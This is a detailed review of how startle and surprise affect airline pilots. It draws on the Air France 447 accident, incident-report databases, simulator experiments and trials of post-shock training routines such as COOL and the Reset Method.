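At about 2:02 the captain left the cockpit, leaving two co-pilots. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, had 2,936 hours of experience, and his colleague had 6,547. They were in cloud at 35,000 feet and expected more turbulence. The pilot flying had said earlier that climbing would have been good, but the air was too warm. As far as anyone can tell, their frame was a routine night cruise with some rough air ahead.

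At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls switched to a backup mode called alternate law, which no longer prevents a stall. As the aircraft rolled to the right, the pilot flying took control, moved his stick left and pulled it back. A stall warning sounded briefly twice. The event was sudden and unexpected, and it happened at night with alarms sounding, so it belongs in the top left cell of the table.

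Eleven seconds later the other pilot correctly said, "we've lost the speeds". The airline had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, and all three pilots had done a simulator exercise on it during the previous year's training. But neither co-pilot called for the procedure. In the model's terms, they had noticed the mismatch but had not found the matching frame. The pilot flying moved the stick almost from one side to the other and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. His colleague read out alert messages in a disorganised way.

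Then the situation improved. The other pilot pointed out that they were climbing and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat. The left-hand airspeed had been wrong for only 29 seconds. By 2:10:49 the nose was a little over 6 degrees up and the roll was under control.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and kept sounding. A wing stalls when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The pilot flying moved the thrust levers to their take-off position and pulled back on the stick. The angle of attack rose from about 6 degrees to 16 as the aircraft reached its highest point, around 38,000 feet.

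At about 2:11, some 15 seconds into the warning, all three airspeed displays were working and agreed. The fault that had started the emergency was over, but the aircraft was now stalling. At 2:11:37 the other pilot took control, and the pilot flying took it back almost at once without saying so.

The captain returned at about 2:11:42. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, after sounding continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft was still stalled, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The airflow into the probes was now so far from normal that the computers rejected the airspeed readings as invalid, along with the angle of attack readings that the stall warning depends on. The captain had to work out what was happening just after he had lost the best clue to the stall.

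At 2:12:02 the pilot flying said, "I have no more displays." Around 15 seconds later he correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid and the stall warning started again.

The warning was silent while the pilots held the nose up and returned when they lowered it. A pilot could reasonably conclude that lowering the nose was causing the problem, or that the warning was false. Nobody knows whether these pilots drew either conclusion, but the warning made it harder for them to reframe the situation correctly.

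At about 2:13:47, both co-pilots were moving their sticks at once. Warnings of the approaching surface began at 2:14:17, and the recording ended 11 seconds later with the nose still 16 degrees up. The crew never diagnosed the stall in the four minutes and 23 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the impact.

### What the accident report can support

In a passage that Landman quotes, the BEA concluded that startle "played a major role" in destabilising the flight path and in the two pilots' understanding of the situation. It added that training centred on familiar exercises had not prepared crews for "fundamental surprise". The report's opening synopsis lists events including the control inputs, the missed procedure and the undiagnosed stall, but does not list startle.

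The conclusion about the flight path is plausible for the first seconds. But the reflex lasts at most about a second and a half, and the nose kept rising for much longer, so something else must have sustained the input. It could have been stress, or the pilot's existing frame, the idea that a higher altitude would be better. If it was the frame, that also explains the first pull on the stick without startle.

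Stress can explain the pilots' four minutes of confusion, if the Landman model is right, and so can surprise that the crew never resolved. A startle reflex cannot, but BEA investigators may have used "startle effect" to cover all three, as many people in aviation do.

The flight recorders stored control movements, aircraft data and the pilots' voices, but not heart rate or muscle tension, and nobody survived to describe what they had felt. The BEA set up a group that included pilots, a doctor and a specialist in cognitive science to study the crew's behaviour, but the group still had to infer startle from that behaviour. It could show that this kind of event startles people and that the pilots' actions were consistent with startle, but not how much of their behaviour startle caused or whether a crew who had not been startled would have recovered.

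The Honourable Company of Air Pilots goes further than the evidence when it attributes the first nose-up input directly to startle reflex. It gives the same explanation for the loss of a CRJ200 cargo jet over northern Sweden in 2016. That aircraft was cruising at night when the display in front of the pilot flying falsely showed the nose rising sharply, and the autopilot disconnected. He pushed forward, which is what a pilot should do if the nose really is rising. He may have been startled, but believing the display would be enough to explain his response.

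### How often pilots are startled

Most of the figures come from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a NASA database of confidential, voluntary reports from pilots and others in aviation. Diarra and colleagues cite a search that found 4,361 reports mentioning surprise and 583 mentioning startle.

Rivera and colleagues read airline and commuter reports from 1994 to 2013 to see what the writers meant by "startle". Of the 181 reports containing a form of the word, 134 described a pilot's reaction in flight. In 49 of those (37 percent), there was an intense stimulus and the pilot either reacted protectively or had to interrupt a task. In one, a balloon passed about 50 feet from the nose and the captain yelled and ducked. In the other 85 reports, the writer probably meant surprise. For example, one pilot reported being startled when the captain reduced power on one engine and turned back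 towards Atlanta without discussing it.

All 902 relevant "surprise" reports fitted the definition of surprise. If the newer search contained the same mix as the older one, only about 160 of its 583 startle reports would describe a real startle. This estimate is rough, partly because a single person classified each report in the earlier study.

A broader search gives a much higher figure. Sharma and Ganuthula (2026), in *Human Factors Associated With Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation*, found startle or surprise language in 2,642 of 38,655 ASRS reports, or 6.8 percent. Their keywords also included "overwhelmed", "shaken" and "panic", and a stricter list reduced the share to 2.7 percent. Loss of control appeared in 7.1 percent of the flagged reports and 3.0 percent of the rest. That doesn't show that startle causes loss of control, since losing control of an aircraft would startle most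 people. The study also combined startle and surprise, so we can't tell from it which of them was linked to loss of control.

None of these counts gives a rate per flight. Reporting is voluntary, and people may not report a surprise that had no consequences.

### Is startle rare or important?

In *Surprise and Startle*, Pooley, a former airline captain and accident investigator, argues that true startle is very rare. He writes that most pilots will finish their careers without experiencing it or having to deal with a startled colleague. He never had a startle reflex in flight or saw one in another pilot. He thinks surprise is common and that pilots often mistakenly call it startle.

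Talone, Rivera and colleagues (2015) take a similar position in *Evaluating Startle, Surprise, and Distraction*. They searched US accident records as well as the ASRS, and over 20 years found only four accident reports that mentioned startle, compared with 26 for surprise and 56 for distraction. They called true startle events "very, very rare", by which they meant events in which the reaction harmed safety. A bird strike or a laser beam can make a pilot flinch without affecting the flight. None of the 49 genuine startle reports in the earlier study involved a loss of control.

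By contrast, the BEA, the Honourable Company of Air Pilots and others say startle plays a large part in fatal accidents. Sharma and Ganuthula also cite their own unpublished survey of 44 airline pilots, 70 percent of whom said they had been startled in flight. That seems to conflict with Pooley's claim, but, as his point about the word suggests, many of the pilots may have meant surprise.

Pooley's personal evidence also has a weakness. He says a pilot flying who has a startle reflex will not recognise it. If he is right, the fact that he doesn't remember having one proves little, and so do other pilots' reports. His observation that he never saw a colleague affected is more useful, though it comes from one career.

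The two positions conflict less than they seem to, and Pooley recommends the Air Pilots briefing to his readers. Fatal loss of control is extremely rare, so startle could be important in those accidents even if most pilots never experience it. Voluntary reports are also a poor source for the worst cases, because crews that lose control completely don't usually survive to file one. The evidence for surprise is stronger. Masson reports that an accident review for EASA found that surprise had worsened the outcome in over 70 percent of cases, and he considers surprise alone more significant in operations than startle.

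Much of the remaining disagreement comes from attributing actions to startle after the event. An investigator sees an inappropriate control input, infers that the pilot was startled, and then explains the input by the startle. This reasoning is circular unless there is separate evidence of a startle. Readers of the same report can also emphasize different terms. Rivera and colleagues say the report on flight 447 lists surprise among the main factors, while Landman quotes its statement about startle.

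Physiological measurements would help, but a racing heart or wide pupils can equally come from fear or stress, so Chen developed separate questionnaires for startle and surprise. When 26 professional pilots filled them in after eight simulated events, their answers fitted two distinct reactions better than a single one. This suggests that people can tell the two apart if they are asked carefully and soon enough after the event.

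Whether a reaction is labelled startle or surprise affects what airlines train for. Landman points out that if startle causes most of the harm, training might concentrate on relaxation or on getting pilots used to sudden shocks. If surprise causes most of it, pilots need practice in making sense of situations that seem inexplicable.

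## What experiments show about startled and surprised pilots

Accident investigators have to infer a pilot's reaction from control movements and voices, but experimenters can present the same emergency with and without warning, or with and without a loud noise, and compare what pilots do. Such experiments are few and small. Pilots mostly responded more slowly or less correctly when an event was unexpected, but the results conflict on whether startle or surprise harms performance more.

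### Practised emergencies without the usual warning

Airline pilots practise a standard set of emergencies in the simulator, and they usually know which one is coming. Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams (2013) tested whether this practice helps when an emergency is unexpected. They gave 18 Boeing 747 pilots a stall, windshear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, each in the familiar form used in training and in a less predictable one.

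The pilots responded correctly when the events came in their familiar form, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press summary of the study. Diarra and colleagues report in their review that when the events came unexpectedly, the pilots responded more slowly and carried out the procedures less well. The pilots may have learned what to do about a stall without much practice in recognising one. The researchers did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised, and they took no physiological measurements, so the study can't separate surprise from startle.

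Kinney and O'Hare (2020) gave 22 pilots an engine failure in a simulator and found that heart rate and pupil size rose more when the failure was unexpected. Diarra and colleagues report that 54.5 percent of pilots landed safely after the unexpected failure, while the rest crashed or attempted to land on water. Nobody crashed after an expected failure. PsyPost's *Eye tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt a pilot's cockpit scan* reports that pilots looked less at their instruments and more outside after the unexpected failure. It also reports that those who landed safely had spent more time looking at the airspeed, attitude and altitude displays than those who crashed.

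The difference in landings is large, but part of it may come from planning rather than from the pilots' reactions, because a pilot who knows the engine is about to fail can choose a landing place in advance. Any comparison between announced and unannounced emergencies has this problem, since a warning both prevents surprise and gives people time to prepare.

### A bang at 240 feet

Martin, Murray and colleagues (2016) startled pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator and reported considerable cognitive impairment in about a third of them (*A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots*). A conference poster by Martin, Murray and Bates, *The Effects of Startle on Pilots During Critical Events*, lists each pilot's results from what appears to be the same experiment.

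Eighteen pilots each flew two approaches by hand in cloud. At 200 feet above the ground they had to decide whether to land. The cloud reached down to about 100 feet, so they would not see the runway and would have to climb away. On the first approach only, the researchers set off a cargo fire bell and a loud bang at 240 feet.

| Response after the bang | Pilots | Lowest height reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
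| Climbed away promptly | 5 | 160 to 170 feet |
| Climbed away slightly late | 6 | 140 to 150 feet |
| Climbed away too early | 2 | 200 and 220 feet |
| Climbed away very late | 3 | 56, 66 and 86 feet |
| Landed | 2 | 0 feet |

On average, pilots descended to 130 feet after the bang and 166 feet without it, leaving out one pilot's careless second approach. The medians differed by only 20 feet (150 with the bang and 170 without), so most of the difference in the averages comes from the five pilots who went far too low.

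Martin and colleagues counted seven poor performances, including the two pilots who climbed away early, a response they called impulsive. Abandoning an approach a few feet too soon is fairly safe, so five of the 18 pilots, or 28 percent, is a better count of the dangerous responses. The poster also overstates the statistical evidence by reporting a p-value below 0.005, when its own figures give about 0.03. *Startle, Freeze and Denial*, by Martin, Murray and Bates, reports a p-value below 0.05, which is consistent with those figures.

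The order of the approaches is a more serious weakness. The startling approach always came first, so by the second the pilots had just practised the same manoeuvre and knew how it would end. The bell also signalled a fire in the hold, and a pilot who believed it had a reason to land. The two landings could therefore have been partly deliberate, although both were from unstable approaches. Fourteen of the 18 pilots said they had noticed a bodily reaction, such as a faster heartbeat, and 11 recalled confusion or indecision. Those reports make startle a plausible cause, but the researchers did not measure it.

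### The same stall, announced and unannounced

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) designed the experiment in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* to fill these gaps. Each of 20 airline pilots faced the same stall twice, once announced and once unannounced. Half faced the announced stall first, and the researchers checked whether the unannounced one surprised the pilots.

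The pilots averaged about 7,000 flying hours. They first had a 20-minute briefing on the FAA's stall recovery steps and practised recovering from eight unusual situations, four of them stalls. In the test, the simulator caused a stall by adding a tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds and trimming the nose up without the pilots' knowledge. The stall was slightly uneven, so one wing would drop if the pilot didn't act.

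The researchers told each pilot that the announced stall would happen as the aircraft crossed a landmark. To hide the unannounced stall, they led the pilots to believe that the stall exercises were over and that the current exercise was a test of illusions of balance and movement. The pilots expected to climb at a landmark and pay attention to how the change of pitch felt. About five seconds before the landmark, a researcher asked for a rating on a motion sickness scale beside the thrust levers, which drew the pilot's eyes away from the flight displays before the stall began.

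The cover story worked. Average surprise, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 1.4 for the announced stall and 8.4 for the unannounced one. The pilots followed the recovery steps less often when surprised, measured by the number who met each requirement.

| Requirement | Announced (of 20) | Unannounced (of 20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch off the autothrottle before moving the controls | 11 | 6 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 | 6 |
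| Keep the nose down firmly and long enough | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 | 3 |

In the unannounced stall, 14 of the 20 pilots met fewer requirements than in the announced one, and none met more. They took 4.1 seconds on average to respond, compared with 2.0 seconds when the stall was announced. All 20 still recovered without getting near a safety limit, and they lost only about 190 feet more altitude.

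The distraction accounts for part of the delay, since a pilot reading a sickness scale can't see the airspeed fall. Landman and colleagues warned that it probably affected the flight measurements, including response time. They treated the recovery steps as the main result, but the distraction may have affected those too. To pass the second requirement, a pilot had to lower the nose first and make no strong roll or rudder input within two seconds of doing so. One pilot pushed the nose down as hard as possible after six seconds, but he failed because a wing was already dropping and he corrected the roll at the same time. Starting late makes this failure more likely because the wing has more time to drop, so the fall from 16 pilots to six doesn't measure how many forgot to lower the nose.

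Several pilots said the distraction was realistic, and real stalls do develop while pilots are looking elsewhere. But the distraction also meant that the experiment measured the effects of surprise and distraction together. A third condition, with the same distraction before an expected stall, would have separated them.

The brief training was another limit. Half the pilots failed the third requirement even when they knew the stall was coming, and Landman and colleagues acknowledge that fully proficient pilots might resist surprise better.

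### Answering numbers during an emergency

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, measured how much mental capacity pilots had to spare after something went wrong. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew a simulated light twin-engined aircraft alone through eight scenarios while listening to a number every 2.5 seconds. They pressed a button once if the number was odd and twice if it was even. The researchers analysed responses to the ten numbers that followed each event, over 28 seconds. After each scenario, the pilots filled in Chen's startle and surprise questionnaires, scored from 1 to 5.

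The table gives the averages. The slowdown is the increase in response time over the pilot's own speed on the runway.

| Scenario | Startle | Surprise | Slowdown (milliseconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal landing | 1.3 | 1.8 | 90 |
| Normal take-off | 1.2 | 1.9 | 130 |
| Lightning strike | 3.3 | 3.4 | 120 |
| Main flight display goes blank | 2.1 | 3.9 | 170 |
| False stall warning | 2.9 | 4.3 | 290 |
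| One flap fails to move | 2.6 | 4.2 | 330 |
| Cargo breaks loose | 2.6 | 4.1 | 330 |
| Engine failure | 2.8 | 4.0 | 460 |

Lightning startled the pilots most but hardly slowed them. They were slowest when the aircraft rolled, yawed or pitched and they had to correct it. To separate these influences, Chen and colleagues fitted a statistical model, which in simplified form is:

*slowdown = 49 × startle rating + 2 × surprise rating + an amount for the scenario + an amount for the pilot*

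Each extra point on the startle scale was associated with responses 49 milliseconds slower. The corresponding figure for surprise, 2 milliseconds, was indistinguishable from zero. After allowing for both ratings, an engine failure added 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, while moving four points from the bottom of the startle scale to the top would add 196. Having to control the aircraft after the engine failed therefore seems to have used more of the pilots' capacity than being startled did. Engine failure also reduced the share of correct answers by about 25 percentage points compared with a normal take-off, while neither startle nor surprise had a significant effect on accuracy.

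The 49-millisecond estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 83 milliseconds. It is also a correlation. The pilots filled in the questionnaires after landing, and one item asked whether the event had immediately caused stress or frustration. A pilot who had struggled with the aircraft might agree with that item because of the struggle. The difficulty would then have both raised the startle rating and slowed the answers.

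The result for surprise comes from comparing pilots who met the same event, because the model gives each scenario its own baseline. Pilots who found an event more surprising than others did were not slower to answer. The comparison can't show whether an unexpected engine failure slows pilots more than an expected one, because no pilot met an expected one. When Chen and colleagues compared whole scenarios, the more surprising ones did produce slower answers (a correlation of 0.72). This evidence is weak, because there were only eight scenarios and they also differed in how much flying they required, but it is a reason not to conclude that surprise is harmless.

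### How long the impairment lasts

Some of the figures that people in aviation quote for how long startle lasts come from laboratory work several decades old. In an experiment by Vlasak (1969), people doing continuous mental subtraction performed worse for about 30 seconds after an unexpected 100-decibel sound. Woodhead (1969) had 108 Royal Navy ratings match symbols while a loudspeaker played a sonic bang, and they performed worse for 17 to 31 seconds. Thackray and Touchstone (1983) used a simulated air traffic radar task and compared a loud noise that startled people with a quieter one that only surprised them. The startled group responded more slowly and made more errors.

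Thackray concluded from such work that people can make simple movements again within one to three seconds of an emergency, but that a startled person may process information poorly for 30 to 60 seconds. Martin and colleagues put the limit of this impairment at 30 seconds and Diarra and colleagues at 60, though they rely on some of the same experiments. None of these three experiments tested pilots in flight, and a person startled by a noise in a laboratory has no problem to solve afterwards.

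More recent evidence comes from the number task, which covers the first 28 seconds after each event. Pilots responded much more slowly to the first number after every event. They recovered quickly after the lightning strike and the blank display, but stayed slow to the end of the test after the engine failure, the flap fault and the cargo shift. The false stall warning also had a lasting effect, possibly because the alarm kept sounding. This suggests that how long pilots are impaired depends largely on whether the event continues to make demands on them. If so, a single figure for "recovery from startle" would be misleading.

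Schwartz and colleagues (2025) found no impairment. People in their laboratory experiment did only one mental task, and they performed slightly better after a startle when the task was demanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that people can compensate quickly when nothing threatens them and no other task competes for their attention. This explanation would reconcile the two results, but it remains untested because neither experiment varied the threat or the number of tasks while keeping the startling stimulus the same.

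### Speed on a side task and choice of action

European regulators have been more concerned with surprise than with startle. Surprise worsened the outcome in most cases in the EASA review that Masson described. A training study published by EASA discusses startle and surprise together, but the worst effects it describes are hasty decisions and pilots who discard well-learned procedures for "the first thing that comes to mind". Those are failures to choose the right action, which a wrong understanding of the situation would produce. The results of the number task, however, point towards startle.

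These findings can all be correct because the experiments measured different things. For example, two pilots might meet an unexpected stall while responding to numbers as a side task. The first might mistake the shaking for turbulence, hold the nose up and answer every number at normal speed. The second might miss three numbers but recognize the stall and lower the nose. The first would do better on the side task, but only the second would be recovering the aircraft. Chen and colleagues also told pilots to put flying first, so a slow answer could mean that a pilot was following that instruction.

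Reaction speed is an ambiguous measure of performance, even when the reaction is part of flying the aircraft. In the approach experiment, the two pilots who reacted fastest to the bang were among those the researchers marked down.

The stall experiment measured choice more directly, but it doesn't show that surprise alone caused the missed steps, because average startle ratings also rose, from 1.2 to 4.3 out of 10. The pilots' anxiety ratings, however, did not differ significantly between the two stalls, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats per minute in both. Surprise changed much more than stress did, so surprise and the distraction are more likely causes of the missed steps than stress.

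The evidence supports two limited conclusions. Pilots follow a known procedure less well when they don't expect to need it, and more startled pilots seem to have slightly less spare mental capacity. Nobody has shown which effect is more dangerous. Researchers could test this by giving pilots the same stall in four versions, announced or unannounced and with or without a bang, and scoring both the recovery and a side task.

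### What a simulator leaves out

Pilots in a simulator know they are physically safe. Chen and colleagues think their pilots were probably less startled than they would have been in a real emergency, and average startle never rose much above the middle of the scale. Since fear strengthens startle, simulator studies may miss the worst effects of startle. Researchers can add social pressure, such as an examiner watching, but they can't ethically make pilots believe they are about to die.

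Surprise is also hard to produce because pilots go to a simulator expecting something to fail, so Landman and colleagues needed a cover story. One of their pilots was surprised because he was convinced a new part of the experiment had begun, which took him out of what he called "performance mode". Chen and colleagues played extra sets of numbers at uneventful moments so that pilots couldn't use them to predict the next event. But with eight scenarios in about two hours, the pilots must have been much more alert to trouble than a crew in the sixth hour of a normal night flight. Martin and colleagues argue that years of trouble-free flying lead pilots to expect that nothing will go wrong, and an afternoon's experiment can't reproduce that experience.

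Some differences may have made the experiments harder than real flights. Chen's airline pilots were flying a small aircraft that most of them did not fly at work, and Landman's had an unfamiliar cockpit with some of the usual equipment missing. Pilots in their own aircraft might have recognised the problem sooner.

### From one pilot to a crew

The stall and number-task experiments tested pilots alone, but airliners fly with two. During the unannounced stall, a second pilot would probably have been watching the airspeed while the first read the sickness scale. A second pilot could also have taken over the radio or the checklist after the engine failure, reducing the load that slowed pilots most.

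No experiment described here measures how often both pilots in a crew fail together. In the approach experiment, 28 percent of pilots went dangerously low. If two pilots reacted independently, both would fail about 8 percent of the time (0.28 × 0.28). The true figure for a crew could be well above 8 percent, because both pilots hear the same bang at the same moment, after the same quiet flight, and see the same misleading instruments. On Air France flight 447, neither co-pilot called for the procedure they had both practised.

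The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 20 crews from a major US airline flew each of two emergencies, one of them a high-altitude failure similar to that of flight 447, and received a grade from 1 to 5. Because each grade covered the whole crew, it shows how well the pilots coped together, but not whether one was startled and the other made up for it.

A second pilot who keeps a clear head may still be unable to take control. Martin, Murray and Bates (2013), in *Pathological Reactions*, describe a case from their interviews with airline pilots in which a captain froze during an approach after setting up a steep descent. The first officer repeatedly warned him, tried several times to take the controls and finally hit him, but none of this worked. The captain recovered only when the aircraft came out of the cloud heading for an apartment building, which they narrowly avoided.

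## Training pilots to recover from startle and surprise

In Casner's study, Boeing 747 pilots handled familiar emergencies less well when they had not been told to expect them. Researchers have tried two remedies. One is varied and unpredictable practice, which is meant to make pilots better at working out unfamiliar problems. The other is a short routine that pilots follow in the first moments after a shock, whatever its cause. Several airlines now teach such routines, although varied practice has produced the better experimental result.

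### Varied practice

*Keep Calm and Reframe* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 experiment in which 20 airline pilots practised flying a light twin-engined aircraft with a fault. When one engine of such an aircraft fails, the other turns the nose and rolls the aircraft towards the failed engine. The pilot counters this with the rudder and the ailerons (the surfaces on the wings that control roll), but these become less effective as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots, they can't counter full power from the working engine, so adding power makes the roll worse.

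Each of the 20 pilots flew 14 practice runs with engine and rudder failures, about half an hour of flying. The researchers explained each failure to ten of them beforehand and had them repeat nearly identical runs before moving on to the next kind. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. For them, the type of failure changed every two runs, and its timing and details varied. The researchers told them what had failed and how to respond only after the first run of each pair.

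In the main test, the right engine lost more than half its thrust during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. None of the pilots had practised landing in that condition. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control, and the other four landed elsewhere. Three pilots in that group had added power when the ailerons stopped working. As the aircraft slowed through 80 knots near the end of the flight, the good engine was at 19 percent of full throttle on average in the varied group and 56 percent in the predictable group.

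That is a large difference for half an hour of practice, but the test used the same principles as the training. The pilots also faced an unrelated problem, an airspeed display that slowly drifted from the true speed. Those with varied practice identified it after 118 seconds on average, and the others after 136 seconds. With nine usable results in each group, the data are compatible with anything from varied practice slowing pilots by about 15 seconds to speeding them up by about 50. The experiment therefore shows that varied practice helped pilots apply what they had learned to a new combination of faults, but not that it made them better at handling surprises in general.

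The main test also came soon after the practice, so the experiment can't show how much of the training's effect would remain after several months of ordinary flying. Three pilots in the varied group had lost aileron control during practice, which may have taught them an especially memorable lesson, but the difference in landings remained statistically significant when they were excluded.

Landman and colleagues applied a similar idea to automation in another experiment. They gave 45 general aviation pilots a course on autopilot functions and then simulated autopilot failures. One group was told the solutions in advance, while the other had to find the best mode still working and was told the answer afterwards. In a later test with new failures, the second group found solutions significantly faster. These failures are closer to the automation surprises that airline crews meet, though the general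 aviation pilots may have had more to learn about autopilots than an airline crew would.

### Four routines for the first moments

Airlines cannot rehearse every fault with pilots, so a routine that works for any fault is attractive. Airlines already taught decision aids for emergencies, but Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* that these begin with a diagnosis. A startled pilot may not be able to make one, so the newer routines start by calming the pilot or slowing the response.

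US Navy pilots used an earlier, informal version of this idea. In an emergency, they would "reset the clock," a small deliberate action that delayed hasty responses and gave them a sense of control.

| Routine | Steps | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unload-Roll-Power | **Unload:** breathe, relax the muscles and make contact with the other pilot. **Roll:** say what you see, hear and feel. **Power:** look ahead, question assumptions and adjust the plan. | 40 KLM pilots in airliner simulators |
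| COOL | **Calm down:** breathe, sit upright and relax the shoulders and hands. **Observe:** call out the basic instrument readings. **Outline:** form a hypothesis about the problem. **Lead:** make a plan and carry it out. | 24 airline pilots in a light-aircraft simulator, 12 of them trained in COOL |
| Aviate-Breathe-Check | **Aviate:** stabilise the flight path. **Breathe:** calm down as in COOL. **Check:** look over the instruments, without having to read them aloud. | 25 airline pilots in the same simulator, 13 of them trained in the routine |
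| Reset Method | Announce a reset, push back into the seat, breathe slowly, tense and relax the muscles, and check on the other pilot. The crew then call out what they observe before drawing conclusions. | Interviews with 10 pilots and a survey of 239 at one airline |

The name Unload-Roll-Power comes from the procedure for recovering an aircraft from an unusual attitude, in which the pilot reduces the load on the wings, rolls level and sets the power. In the routine, the words refer to the pilot's state of mind. Masson says the routine is meant to shorten the effect of startle on the crew's work, not to stop the reflex.

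### Approval and ratings

Pilots rated these routines highly, giving Unload-Roll-Power an average of 8.3 out of 10 and COOL a median of 4 out of 5. Their approval matters because pilots are unlikely to use a routine they think is pointless. But the ratings are poor evidence that the routines work, since a pilot who has just used one cannot know how the same flight would have gone without it.

*Startle Effect Management* (2018), a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for EASA, tested the Unload-Roll-Power routine on volunteer pilots from KLM, which had helped to develop it. Researchers scored the pilots using KLM's own list of observable behaviours. After training, pilots were better at collecting information following an unexpected event, and a classroom session followed by simulator coaching worked better than the classroom session alone. The training fitted into an ordinary recurrent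 session, but NLR thought pilots would need more repetition for the effects to last.

Landman and colleagues object that the pilots' task in that trial was to carry out the routine properly, not to make the best decisions. The objection is serious because "Roll" tells pilots to say what they observe, so a rise in information collection may partly show that they followed the instruction. However, the trial used Boeing 737 and 747 simulators, which makes its setting more realistic than that of the experiments on COOL and Aviate-Breathe-Check.

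### When the routine gets in the way of flying

The COOL experiment measured the flying of 12 pilots who had learned COOL and a control group of 12 who had not. Both groups had a briefing on startle and surprise and practised handling the same faults. Each pilot then flew four test flights alone. On one, cargo broke loose during take-off and slid towards the tail, which threw the nose up. On the other three, a flap stuck on one wing, a bird strike set off a false stall warning, or the airspeed display drifted.

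*Testing the Applicability of a Checklist-Based Startle Management Method in the Simulator*, by Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, reports on 12 pilots who used COOL, with no comparison group. Their average age, flying hours and ranks match those of the trained group in the controlled experiment, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same trial.

The researchers scored each pilot against a set of criteria. The criteria for immediate flying included keeping the nose from rising past 20 degrees, and those for good decisions included landing without full flap after the flap fault. The table gives the average share of criteria that pilots met.

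| What the researchers scored | With COOL | Without COOL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate flying | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosis of the fault | 50% | 50% |
| Decisions afterwards | 60% | 34% |

Both differences were statistically significant. The two groups identified the same number of faults, so better diagnosis does not explain the gain in decisions. Pilots who had used COOL seem instead to have been more cautious. When the cargo shifted, for instance, nobody in either group worked out what had happened, but five of 11 trained pilots flew higher than planned to gain a margin of safety, compared with one of 11 in the control group.

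The decline in immediate flying performance is more worrying. The researchers had told pilots to recover the aircraft before starting the routine, and the pilots had agreed. Yet after the cargo shift, five of the eight trained pilots whose recordings showed the order of their actions began calling out instrument readings before they had recovered. One breathed deeply and read out the pitch, bank and altitude while the nose passed 30 degrees and the stall warning sounded.

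Bad timing doesn't explain all of the loss. Four trained pilots let the aircraft bank too far after the flap fault, and recordings survive for two of them. Neither had started the readings first. The routine may have distracted pilots in less obvious ways, or some of the difference may be chance. Van Middelaar (2018), in *Startle and Surprise Intervention Training*, a thesis on what appears to be the same experiment, found no significant difference in the response to the first disturbance but better handling of a second one. The size of the harm therefore seems to depend on how the researchers scored the flying. The experiment may also have encouraged the mistake, because the pilots knew they were testing the routine and had its steps attached to the control column.

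### Putting the aircraft first

*Easy as ABC* (Piras, Landman and colleagues, 2023) tested a shorter routine that started with flying the aircraft and no longer required pilots to read out the instruments, which some had found too demanding in COOL. The trial repeated the cargo shift and the flap fault with 13 pilots trained in the routine and 12 in a control group.

The routine had no significant effect on stress, mental effort or performance. Piras and colleagues measured performance by whether pilots avoided the normal landing flap, which would have made either aircraft much harder to control. After the cargo shift, two of 13 trained pilots selected that setting, compared with five of 12 control pilots. After the flap fault, six of 11 trained pilots selected it, compared with five of 12 control pilots. The paper does not give recovery times, so it can't show whether putting "Aviate" first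 stopped pilots from running the routine too early. The study also did not reproduce the clear improvement in decision-making found with COOL.

The best evidence for the shorter routine is that pilots found it easier to use. *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck* (Piras, 2022), the thesis behind the trial, reports that after a sudden upset they applied it more often than earlier pilots had applied COOL. They also rated it more useful than COOL after the cargo shift (7.0 versus 5.2), but not after the flap fault. Different pilots gave the two sets of ratings. The COOL group had originally used a scale of 1 to 5, and the thesis does not explain how their scores were converted.

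The Reset Method has a similar safeguard. Pilots protect themselves and bring the flight path under control before they start a reset. In a loss of cabin pressure, according to Halldale's *First Look*, they would first put on their oxygen masks and control the aircraft. The airline introduced the method in 2017, so this order was not a response to the COOL results.

### Use on real flights

The Reset Method is the only one of the four with systematic evidence from airline service. For *Recovery from startle and surprise* (2025), Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues surveyed pilots at the European airline that uses the method. The airline had trained them with a briefing, a lightning strike in virtual reality and a three-and-a-half-hour simulator session.

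Of the 239 pilots who replied, 217 had been startled or surprised in flight, and 85 of those (39 percent) had used the method. Some of the others may have had their experience before 2017, so the figure may understate how readily pilots use the method. Most users took deep breaths and checked on their colleague, but fewer carried out the remaining steps. Seventy-one of the 85 found the method moderately or very useful, and the largest improvement they reported was in stress.

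When Vlaskamp and colleagues surveyed pilots about particular effects, about 4 percent of users said their heart rate had got worse, and between 9 and 14 percent reported harm to other things, such as their decisions or their awareness of the situation. Blundell, van Rooij and colleagues (2024) wrote in an aviation safety magazine that no pilot had reported negative effects, but that is true only of the survey's general question about usefulness.

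Only about 7 percent of the airline's 3,500 pilots replied, and those who liked the method may have been more willing to answer. The researchers also had no flight data for comparing pilots who used the method with those who did not. The survey shows that some airline pilots remember to use a routine after a real shock and think it helps, but it is still unknown whether they fly better afterwards.

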